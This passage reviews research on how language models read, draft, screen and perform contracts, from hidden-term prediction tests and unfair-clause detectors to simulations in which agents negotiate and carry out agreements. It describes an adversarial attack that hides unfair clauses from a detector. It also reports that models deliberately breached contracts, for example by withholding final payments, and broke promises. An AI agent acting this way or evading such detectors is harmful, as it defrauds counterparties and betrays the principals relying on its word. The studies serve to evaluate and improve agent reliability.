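An exploitable clause works because the other side does not foresee its effect. In experiments that bear on this kind of foresight, Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid one term, described a dispute that the term would have settled, and asked readers to choose among four possible outcomes. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

On questions about three contracts, six leading language models were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for 48 lawyers and judges and 55 percent for 465 members of the public. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly, while Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1, generally considered the weakest of the six, scored 82 and 70 percent. On 119 recent commercial contracts, the six models' scores ranged only from 84 to 92 percent. Better models may therefore predict somewhat more accurately, but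 weaker ones do nearly as well on a typical contract.

Models did much worse on unusual terms. They were right 93.6 percent of the time when the hidden term followed usual practice or the law's default rule, but 59.8 percent of the time when it reversed the default. All six models missed the same five contracts, all of which contained a reversal. One was a licence that let its holder pass the rights on to anyone without asking the owner.

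One such term, in a supply contract between the bottle maker CKS and Milo's Tea, let CKS deliver and bill for bottles it had held for more than three months because of an order or a forecast. In the dispute that Arbel and Hoffman wrote, Milo's mentions that it expects to need an extra 110,000 bottles, CKS makes them, and Milo's no longer wants them. Under the hidden term, Milo's has to pay. Lawyers did worse on this question than the public. Most of those who got it wrong were misled by their experience with the more common arrangement, in which only a signed purchase order creates a debt.

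The models did better on that question but failed the next one, about the price CKS could charge. The correct answer was that CKS could choose between the current market price and the cost of materials and storage. Models correctly answered that Milo's must pay in 84 runs, but they didn't give the right price in any of them. In nearly all of these runs, they chose the fixed price that appeared elsewhere in the contract.

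These readers had to guess at text they couldn't see, whereas an agent reviewing a contract can read the clause. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a drafter could beat any model by reversing a convention. A reader with strong expectations might be the first to notice a term that breaks them. The experiment is better evidence about gaps in contracts, as in Hart's contract for coal, than about misleading clauses.

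The finding is fairly reassuring about gaps, because the mine gains less by exploiting the gap if a court can work out from the rest of the contract what the parties would have agreed about ash in the coal. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties could name in the contract the model whose reading a court should consider, so that neither side can shop for a favourable model after a dispute begins. However, this might also give a stronger agent a new way to exploit a weaker one. The models' predictions shifted when the researchers rewrote the surrounding text, so a skilled drafter could test different wordings on the named model until it filled the gaps in the drafter's favour.

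The six models also tended to fail on the same contracts, with an average correlation of 0.54 between their errors. Having another company's model check the draft would therefore catch fewer mistakes than it would if the models' errors were independent.

### Software that looks for unfair terms

Researchers built detectors of unfair clauses before chatbots became common. *CLAUDETTE* (2018) searched the terms of service of online platforms for clauses that could be unfair under European consumer law. That law treats a term as unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Examples include clauses that send disputes to arbitration in a distant country or limit liability for injuries.

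In *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective*, Singhal, Anish and colleagues (2023) built a detector for sentences in commercial contracts that seem unfair to the engineers and analysts who have to carry them out. It was 84 percent accurate, but that figure means little without knowing how common unfair sentences are. In the *CLAUDETTE* data, for example, nine clauses out of ten are fair, so a program that approved every clause would be 90 percent accurate without finding a single unfair one.

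Drafters also have a reason to evade a detector that screens their contracts. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding a few irrelevant words to an unfair clause could make a detector trained on the *CLAUDETTE* data classify it as fair. One of the most effective attacks cut the detector's accuracy on unfair clauses from about 80 percent to 17 percent. Nineteen people also tried to pick out the altered sentence from a group of four. They found it easily when the added text contained fragments of words, and less often when it consisted of whole words.

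That attack kept the software from detecting the clause but left its legal meaning clear to a human reader. It also exploited weaknesses specific to one small classifier, so its success rate can't be used to predict how well it would work on current language models. A drafter who wanted to mislead a modern agent would more likely use ordinary legal wording whose consequences are hard to work out.

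### Flaws planted on purpose

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to plant flaws in more than 7,500 versions of real American contracts, then checked whether four models could tell the altered contracts from the originals. To show what one flaw can cost, the paper cites a court case in which a contract without a waiver of certain damages led to a $14.5 million liability, more than twenty times the fee for the work.

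The next table gives the results of a test in which the researchers removed something important from contracts, so that the altered documents no longer made sense as a whole. The test also included the originals, so about half of the contracts were sound. The last row, added for comparison, gives the score a program would get by always reporting a flaw.

| Model | Flawed contracts it caught | Alarms that were correct | All answers that were correct |
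|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.1% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.5% | 43.0% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.7% | 36.9% | 33.7% |
| Always reporting a flaw | 100% | 50% | 50% |

No model did better than the program that flags every contract. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to catch almost all the flawed contracts, but it also flagged nearly all the sound ones. A firm that used it this way would have to reread nearly every contract. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because real contracts contain ambiguities that nobody planted. The models were also asked for only a yes or no about an entire document, which is a very crude question.

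When the models had to point to the flaw and explain it, they wrote clearly but left out much of what mattered. Even the best model named the correct law less than 14 percent of the time.

The planted flaws were contradictions, omissions and muddled terms. They resemble drafting mistakes, and none was meant to benefit one party. The researchers did not test lawyers on the same contracts, so it is unclear how hard the task was. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and models from late 2026 might do far better.

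*ContractEval* (2025) tested how well different models find risky clauses in commercial contracts. Proprietary models did better than open ones, and increasing model size brought diminishing improvements. Models did clearly worse on rare types of clause and on long clauses. If that still holds, a drafter who wanted to hide a risky term from a model would have a better chance with a long clause of a rare type.

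Lawyers already worry about one such clause, the *most-favoured-nation clause*, which promises a customer terms at least as good as anyone else gets. Artificial Lawyer's *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review* (2025) explains that the clause can also bind a company that later buys the supplier, and that the buyer may not find out until after the purchase. The clause is uncommon, and drafters often phrase it in subtle ways that AI reviewers can miss. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), which compares legal AI products, also lists it among the concepts that some products did not understand well enough.

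In the same report, Vals AI asked the products to find every disclaimer of warranties in a contract that had three. Each product found only one or two. An agent that stops at the first relevant clause could miss the harmful one, whether or not anyone separated the clauses deliberately.

### Lawyers against models

A principal who doesn't trust a model to review a contract can hire a lawyer, and lawyers did better than AI products when Vals AI tested both on *redlining*. Redlining means marking changes on a draft, often one from the other side, and is the task closest to negotiation. Lawyers met 79.7 percent of the criteria for good redlining, while the two AI products that attempted it met 65.0 and 53.6 percent, a gap larger than the margins of error. A language model graded the work using reference answers from law firms, which might favour work that looks like a law firm's.

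Drafting from scratch gave a different result. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test of 13 AI tools on 30 drafting tasks. Lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7 percent of the time, the best lawyer 70 percent, and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3 percent. Gemini therefore produced 22 reliable drafts, one more than the best lawyer.

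Other comparisons are smaller or come from companies that sell legal software. In *LawFlow* (2025), an expert read two agreements drafted by models and preferred one of them to a law student's version. Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024), in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, reported that advanced models matched or beat junior lawyers at spotting legal issues, but the researchers worked for Onit, a legal software company. The newest tests also come from vendors. GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench* compares the company's product with general assistants running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GC AI's product wins in every category. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), based on 3,282 comparisons, similarly concludes that general-purpose AI gets the most important provisions wrong.

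Models may be stronger at drafting and lawyers at redlining. A first draft mostly requires standard language, which models have seen in enormous quantities, while redlining requires deciding which of the other side's terms are worth contesting, which depends on what the client needs. If models are weaker at redlining, a weak agent would be at greater risk when it receives a contract than when it writes one. However, the two results come from different tests, products and lawyers, and better models have appeared since.

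A model's advice may also depend on who the client is. Snell (2026), in *Artificial Incompetence?*, asked ChatGPT to help different invented clients negotiate a commercial lease. It recommended renegotiation less often, and suggested smaller changes, when the client was an individual rather than a company or nonprofit. An individual could therefore get worse terms than a company using the same model. The advice may rest on an assumption that individuals have less bargaining power and should ask for less, but a tenant who follows it may miss changes the landlord would have accepted.

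### A test with a planted advantage

None of these reviewers faced an author who was trying to hide something from them. An experiment could test this case by giving the seller's agent a contract that includes the forecast clause from the sale of machines in half of the trials. The buyer's agent could accept the clause, strike it out or bargain over the price. If the clause costs the buyer $2,000 on average, a buyer's agent that understands it should either remove it or get about $2,000 off the price. If the agent signs at the same price with and without the clause, the seller has gained $2,000 that a score based on price would not count.

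Researchers could then run the experiment with a strong and a weak model in each role. If weak buyers signed no matter which model had written the contract, the problem would be poor reading. If they signed mainly when a strong model had written it, the strong model's drafting would be part of the cause. Luminance's demonstration could not separate these explanations because its software acted for both parties.

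The $2,000 would still be the experimenters' estimate. To measure what a clause actually costs, they would have to let the agents operate under the contract after signing it, as in the simulations in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026).

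## Simulations in which agents sign a contract and then perform it

A customer who promises to pay a caterer in advance can lose the money if the food doesn't arrive, so the cost of the promise depends on what both sides do after signing. For *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues built ContractSim, a simulation in which language models negotiate a contract in one stage and carry one out in another.

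### A catering contract over eleven weeks

In the main version, a customer with $200 wants at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in each of five delivery weeks. A caterer with $20 or $40 buys tomatoes, mozzarella and basil and makes the dishes. The two agents have up to 50 rounds to agree in ordinary language on prices, deliveries and payments, and may add any other terms. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

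The contract then runs for 11 weeks. The customer pays in the odd weeks and the caterer delivers in the even weeks, so one payment date comes after the last delivery. The agents cannot talk, renegotiate or get refunds during this stage.

The six settings differ in how much the dishes are worth to the customer, how much money the caterer starts with, and how uncertain its supplies are. In the most uncertain settings, each ingredient is equally likely to be cheap or expensive in any week. The caterer pays for its full order, but anywhere from half to all of it arrives. Up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil before the next delivery.

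### Contracts as constraints on conduct

To score contracts written in ordinary language, Sajja and colleagues turn each one into a test that a complete record of payments and deliveries either passes or fails. If τ is the record, then C(τ) is 1 when both sides did everything they owed and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for what the two sides do in every situation. The *satisfaction probability* is the chance that the record passes when the two sides follow a given policy:

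- P_sat(π, C) = E[C(τ) | π]

Suppose a caterer with no stock owes two soups and needs one tomato for each. If it orders three tomatoes, one, two or three arrive with equal chance, so the satisfaction probability for that week is two thirds. If it orders four, at least two arrive and the probability is 1. Over five such weeks, a caterer that always ordered three and kept no leftovers would fulfil the whole contract 13 percent of the time. The researchers consider a contract reliable if the probability of fulfilling all of it is at least 95 percent, which requires about 99 percent for each of the five deliveries.

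If a contingency clause in the contract allows two pastas in place of a pizza, a record with one pizza missing and two extra pastas still passes the test.

Gemini 3.6 Flash translated each contract into its prices, deliveries and payments, plus four kinds of contingency clause: substituting dishes, deducting a shortfall from the next payment, carrying a shortfall over to the next delivery, and ending the contract after a breach. A trap written in any other form would not have affected the score, but the researchers read all the signed contracts and found that the translation had captured their terms. The models had written plain schedules, with no unusual clause that could have hidden an advantage.

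### Three reference players

ContractSim includes three programs that serve as opponents and as standards of comparison:

- The *complier* keeps the contract whatever the other side does, and earns as much as it can within the terms.
- The *exploiter* takes what a complier gives and returns nothing. As a customer it never pays, and as a caterer it never delivers.
- The *conditional complier* keeps the contract until it sees the other side breach, and then stops for good.

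The researchers value a contract by what each side could expect to gain if both were conditional compliers. A contract is mutually beneficial if neither side expects to do worse than with no deal.

### What the models agreed to

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated as customer and caterer in all nine pairings, three times in each setting. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and 135 of the contracts (84.9 percent) were mutually beneficial. The other 24 left at least one side expecting a loss, as some supply contracts did in Liang and Xu's experiment.

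The problems were concentrated in the two most uncertain settings. In the harder one, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that were mutually beneficial on average. Its rules leave very little room for mutual gain. The caterer has to order four units of every ingredient, at an average cost of $24, to be certain of making one of each dish in the first delivery week, but the customer values those dishes at only $21. Leftovers make later weeks cheaper, so a good contract is possible, but a small error in price or quantity can eliminate the gain.

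The scoring rule probably makes these contracts look worse than they would be in practice. When a contract did not specify what happens after a shortfall, the rule treated a single missing soup as ending the contract permanently, although a real customer would usually rather have the remaining deliveries.

A simple negotiating program reached better contracts than the models did, although, like them, it knew only its own side's private information. The program starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches. But the comparison favours the program, because the researchers ran it many times with different minimum targets and kept only the best reliable contracts, while each model pairing's result is an average over three negotiations.

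None of the 159 contracts had a contingency clause. The researchers calculated that well-chosen clauses would have let both sides gain more at the same reliability. When they added a sentence to the prompts warning of default and suggesting such clauses, the models wrote more of them, but the contracts became hardly any more reliable. The models could evidently write contingency clauses but had more trouble identifying which one would help.

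Unlike the models in the drafting contest, these agents could refuse a bad contract, but they still signed some. The results don't show that a stronger agent got better terms from a weaker one, because the three models come from different providers and the researchers did not choose them to differ in ability by a known amount. Both agents were also instructed to state every price, delivery and payment, which left few gaps for a clever drafter to use.

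### Who broke the contract first

The researchers used software to prepare 180 contracts for the models to perform, rather than using the ones the models had negotiated. The software chose terms that maximised the two sides' combined expected gain at various levels of reliability. A fresh agent, with no record of any negotiation, then performed each contract against one of the three programs. An agent therefore could not insert a term while negotiating and profit from it while performing the contract, and no language model ever faced another.

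There were 4,860 of these games, including some between two programs. The table shows how the models did against the conditional complier, which breaches on purpose only if the other side has done so. Gains are in dollars, measured relative to having no deal.

| Model | Role | Games in which it breached first | Average gain | Conditional complier's gain in that role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Customer | 90.0% | 166.1 | 143.8 |
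| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Customer | 44.4% | 155.8 | 143.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Customer | 27.2% | 147.1 | 143.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Caterer | 41.7% | 53.9 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Caterer | 28.9% | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Caterer | 16.1% | 40.7 | 49.0 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived. It kept to the contract in 83 percent of payment weeks. Withholding payment earned it $22, or 16 percent, more than the conditional complier earned in its place.

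GPT-5.6-Sol breached most often as a customer and Claude Opus 5 as a caterer, so no model was the least trustworthy in both roles. Gemini 3.6 Flash breached least often as a caterer but still earned less than the reference player.

Some breaches were mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' reasoning and classified about 94 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 percent of the caterers'. About two thirds of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, such as running out of an ingredient. A customer only has to pay, so it has fewer ways to fail by accident. The classification is preliminary, and 63 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

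The agents' instructions explain the remaining breaches better than the difficulty of the contracts does. The models breached about as often when the contract was easy to fulfil, and the prompts told them to maximise their own gain and mentioned no penalty for breach. An agent that withheld the last payment was following its instructions, although many principals would not want an agent to do this.

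Breach rates also varied with what the contract was for. The researchers repeated the hardest setting, originally a catering contract, as a contract for cleaning hotel rooms and as one for hosting AI models, with the same structure but larger sums. Averaged over both roles and all three opponents, Claude Opus 5 breached first in 32 percent of eligible games in the catering version, 44 percent in the hotel version and 57 percent in the hosting version. The researchers describe behaviour across the versions as broadly consistent, but a principal could hardly rely on a breach rate that nearly doubles between the catering and hosting versions.

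The models were better at protecting themselves than at performing their own obligations. When the exploiter broke the contract first, the models nearly always stopped performing, though not always at once. As a caterer whose customer never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost almost $20 on average before it stopped, while GPT-5.6-Sol bought nothing and lost nothing.

### A final payment due after delivery

Sajja and colleagues print one of the prepared contracts in full. In each delivery week, the caterer must deliver two pizzas, two pastas and two soups, which are priced at $36 in total and worth $70 to the customer. The price for the whole contract is $180. Each week's ingredients cost the caterer about $24 if everything it orders arrives, and more if some of the order is lost.

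Suppose the customer had to pay $36 after each delivery. In week 9 it has a good reason to pay, because the caterer would otherwise cancel the last delivery and the customer would lose $70 worth of food. In week 11 the caterer has already delivered everything, so it cannot retaliate if the customer doesn't pay. The customer gains $170 in total if it pays and $206 if it doesn't, while the caterer's profit falls from $60 to $24 if the customer doesn't pay.

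A caterer that foresees this has no reason to make the last delivery, so the customer has no reason to pay in week 9 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so strictly self-interested players would never start. The models either did not reason that far back or did not act on the conclusion, since GPT-5.6-Sol usually made the first five payments.

The actual contract makes the last payment very small, but it does so by having the customer pay most of the price early.

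| After week | Customer has paid | Food delivered, at contract prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $62 | $0 |
| 3 | $130 | $36 |
| 5 | $142 | $72 |
| 7 | $173 | $108 |
| 9 | $174 | $144 |
| 10 | $174 | $180 |
| 11 | $180 | $180 |

The customer can now gain only $6 by withholding the last payment, but the caterer can gain much more by stopping its deliveries. After week 3 it has received $130 and made one of its five deliveries. The other four would cost it at least $96 and bring in only $50. If it stops, the customer has paid $130 for food worth $70 and is $60 worse off than with no deal. Claude Opus 5 did something similar in one game the researchers describe. It delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and then deliberately stopped.

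The contract gives the customer limited protection against this. The customer may deduct the value of any missing food from the next payment, but cannot recover more than the amount of that payment. If the caterer delivers nothing in week 4, for example, the customer is owed $36 but the next payment is only $12. The same clause would cover the whole loss if the customer paid after each delivery. An agent that checked the clause but not the payment dates would probably approve it.

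This weakness was unintentional. The software that chose the schedule was designed as if both sides would comply, so it did not screen out schedules that tempted them to breach. Caterers in these settings also start with little money and often need an advance to buy ingredients. The prepared contracts may therefore have offered more or fewer opportunities for breach than contracts the models would have negotiated themselves.

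A risky payment date is not necessarily an exploitable term, because a caterer that expects to lose a final payment of $36 nine times out of ten could ask for about $32 more in the earlier payments, or for a smaller final payment. But the agents in the second stage received finished contracts, so they could not ask for changes.

### Telling agents to keep their word

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompts. In one version, they told agents to plan ahead and to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side had done so. In another, they told agents that the game was repeated and that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached. These instructions cut the rate of first breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. A general instruction to plan for uncertainty had no significant effect.

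Customers with both instructions lost most of the extra money they had made by breaching and earned about as much as the conditional complier. Caterers earned much less than it did, probably because a caterer must buy spare ingredients to be sure of delivering, while a customer already has the money it owes. Either way, a principal who cares only about profit has a reason to leave such instructions out.

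No later contract actually followed, so the experiment measured the effect of a sentence about repetition, not of repetition itself. In theory, real repetition should work well. Suppose the caterer would refuse all future contracts after one breach. Paying is then the better choice for the customer if it gives the next contract enough weight relative to the present one:

- minimum weight = (gain from breaching − gain from complying) ÷ (gain from breaching − gain when neither side performs)

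With $36 due after each delivery, this is (206 − 170) ÷ (206 − 0), or about 0.17, so even a very impatient customer should pay. But the threat is much weaker if the customer can find another caterer who hasn't heard about the breach. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simpler games where each player gains by cheating. Repetition made language models cooperate, but the effect shrank drastically when their partners kept changing. Contracts that automatically moved money between the players worked better, as did a neutral third party that could act for them.

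ContractSim has no courts, damages or reputations, so its breach rates are poor predictions for firms that could be sued. They do show how often the agents breach when only the prompt restrains them.

### Promises with and without enforcement

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares enforced and unenforced agreements. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. One has almost only red chips and the other almost only blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps, but nothing forces them to keep these promises.

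On average, the six models broke 32 percent of these promises, with rates ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B. In both families with two models, the larger model broke a smaller share. Qwen3-235B broke 39 percent, compared with 94 percent for Qwen3-30B, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 13 percent, compared with 53 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The count includes promises that an agent could not keep because it had run out of chips, so the larger models aren't necessarily more honest.

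Wyse and colleagues then let the agents sign software-enforced contracts for particular squares. The players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose 68 percent and the other's did not change significantly, so the better-placed player gained little from its stronger bargaining position. Other contracts, which let the players transfer points at the end of the game, were often very one-sided. Both players always ran on the same model, so the differences between their results came from their positions and the form of the contract, not from a difference in capability.

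Contracts in ordinary language sometimes made results worse. On boards where both players needed help, both finished 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with one that software could execute, and 46 percent with one in ordinary language that another model had to interpret. The contracts usually covered too few squares to get both players across. Agents with ordinary-language contracts often treated them as complete anyway, citing them as a reason not to make the further trades they needed. This could hurt both players even if neither tried to exploit the gap.

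Promise-keeping also varies a great deal between tests. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced a move in a one-round game, then let them choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases. Qwen3-30B departed least often, at 29.4 percent, although it broke the most promises on the board of coloured squares. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own commitments. When a model departed from its announcement, its written reasoning usually showed little or no sign of recognising a broken promise.

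A partner can sometimes limit the damage if it hears about a change of plan in time. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) therefore counts an agreement as abandoned only if an agent acts against its public commitment without first revising it openly. In ContractSim the agents could not send messages after signing, so every breach came without warning.

### Hold-up between two capable agents

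In ContractSim, agents could break a contract but could not renegotiate it. Renegotiation makes hold-up possible, as in the coal mine example. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*.

A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The machine is worth nothing to anyone else. Without a contract, the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the money and then offer almost nothing.

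An *option* gives the buyer the right to buy at $15,000. If the buyer has no other way to get the machine, it will pay that price for an adapted one, and the seller makes $7,000. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and name a new price, the seller faces the same risk as before. The table compares the agents with people who played the same kind of game in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

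| Contract | Human sellers who adapted | Agents that adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, renegotiation allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

The agent sellers were right to be cautious. When the researchers asked agent buyers what they would pay for a machine that the seller had already adapted, none offered more than $1,000. The sellers predicted that buyers would take nearly all the value, so they refused to invest. This kept them from being underpaid, but each pair lost the $4,000 that adapting the machine would have added after its cost.

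This is the best evidence so far that language models can foresee how the other side will use a contract against them. However, the task was much easier than reading a real contract, because the researchers wrote the terms and the prompts set out every possible move and payoff. The results were the same whichever of the two models played the seller, so they show no effect of the difference in capability between them. Yao and colleagues used no other models in the contract games, so it is unknown whether a much weaker seller would have spent the $8,000 and lost it.
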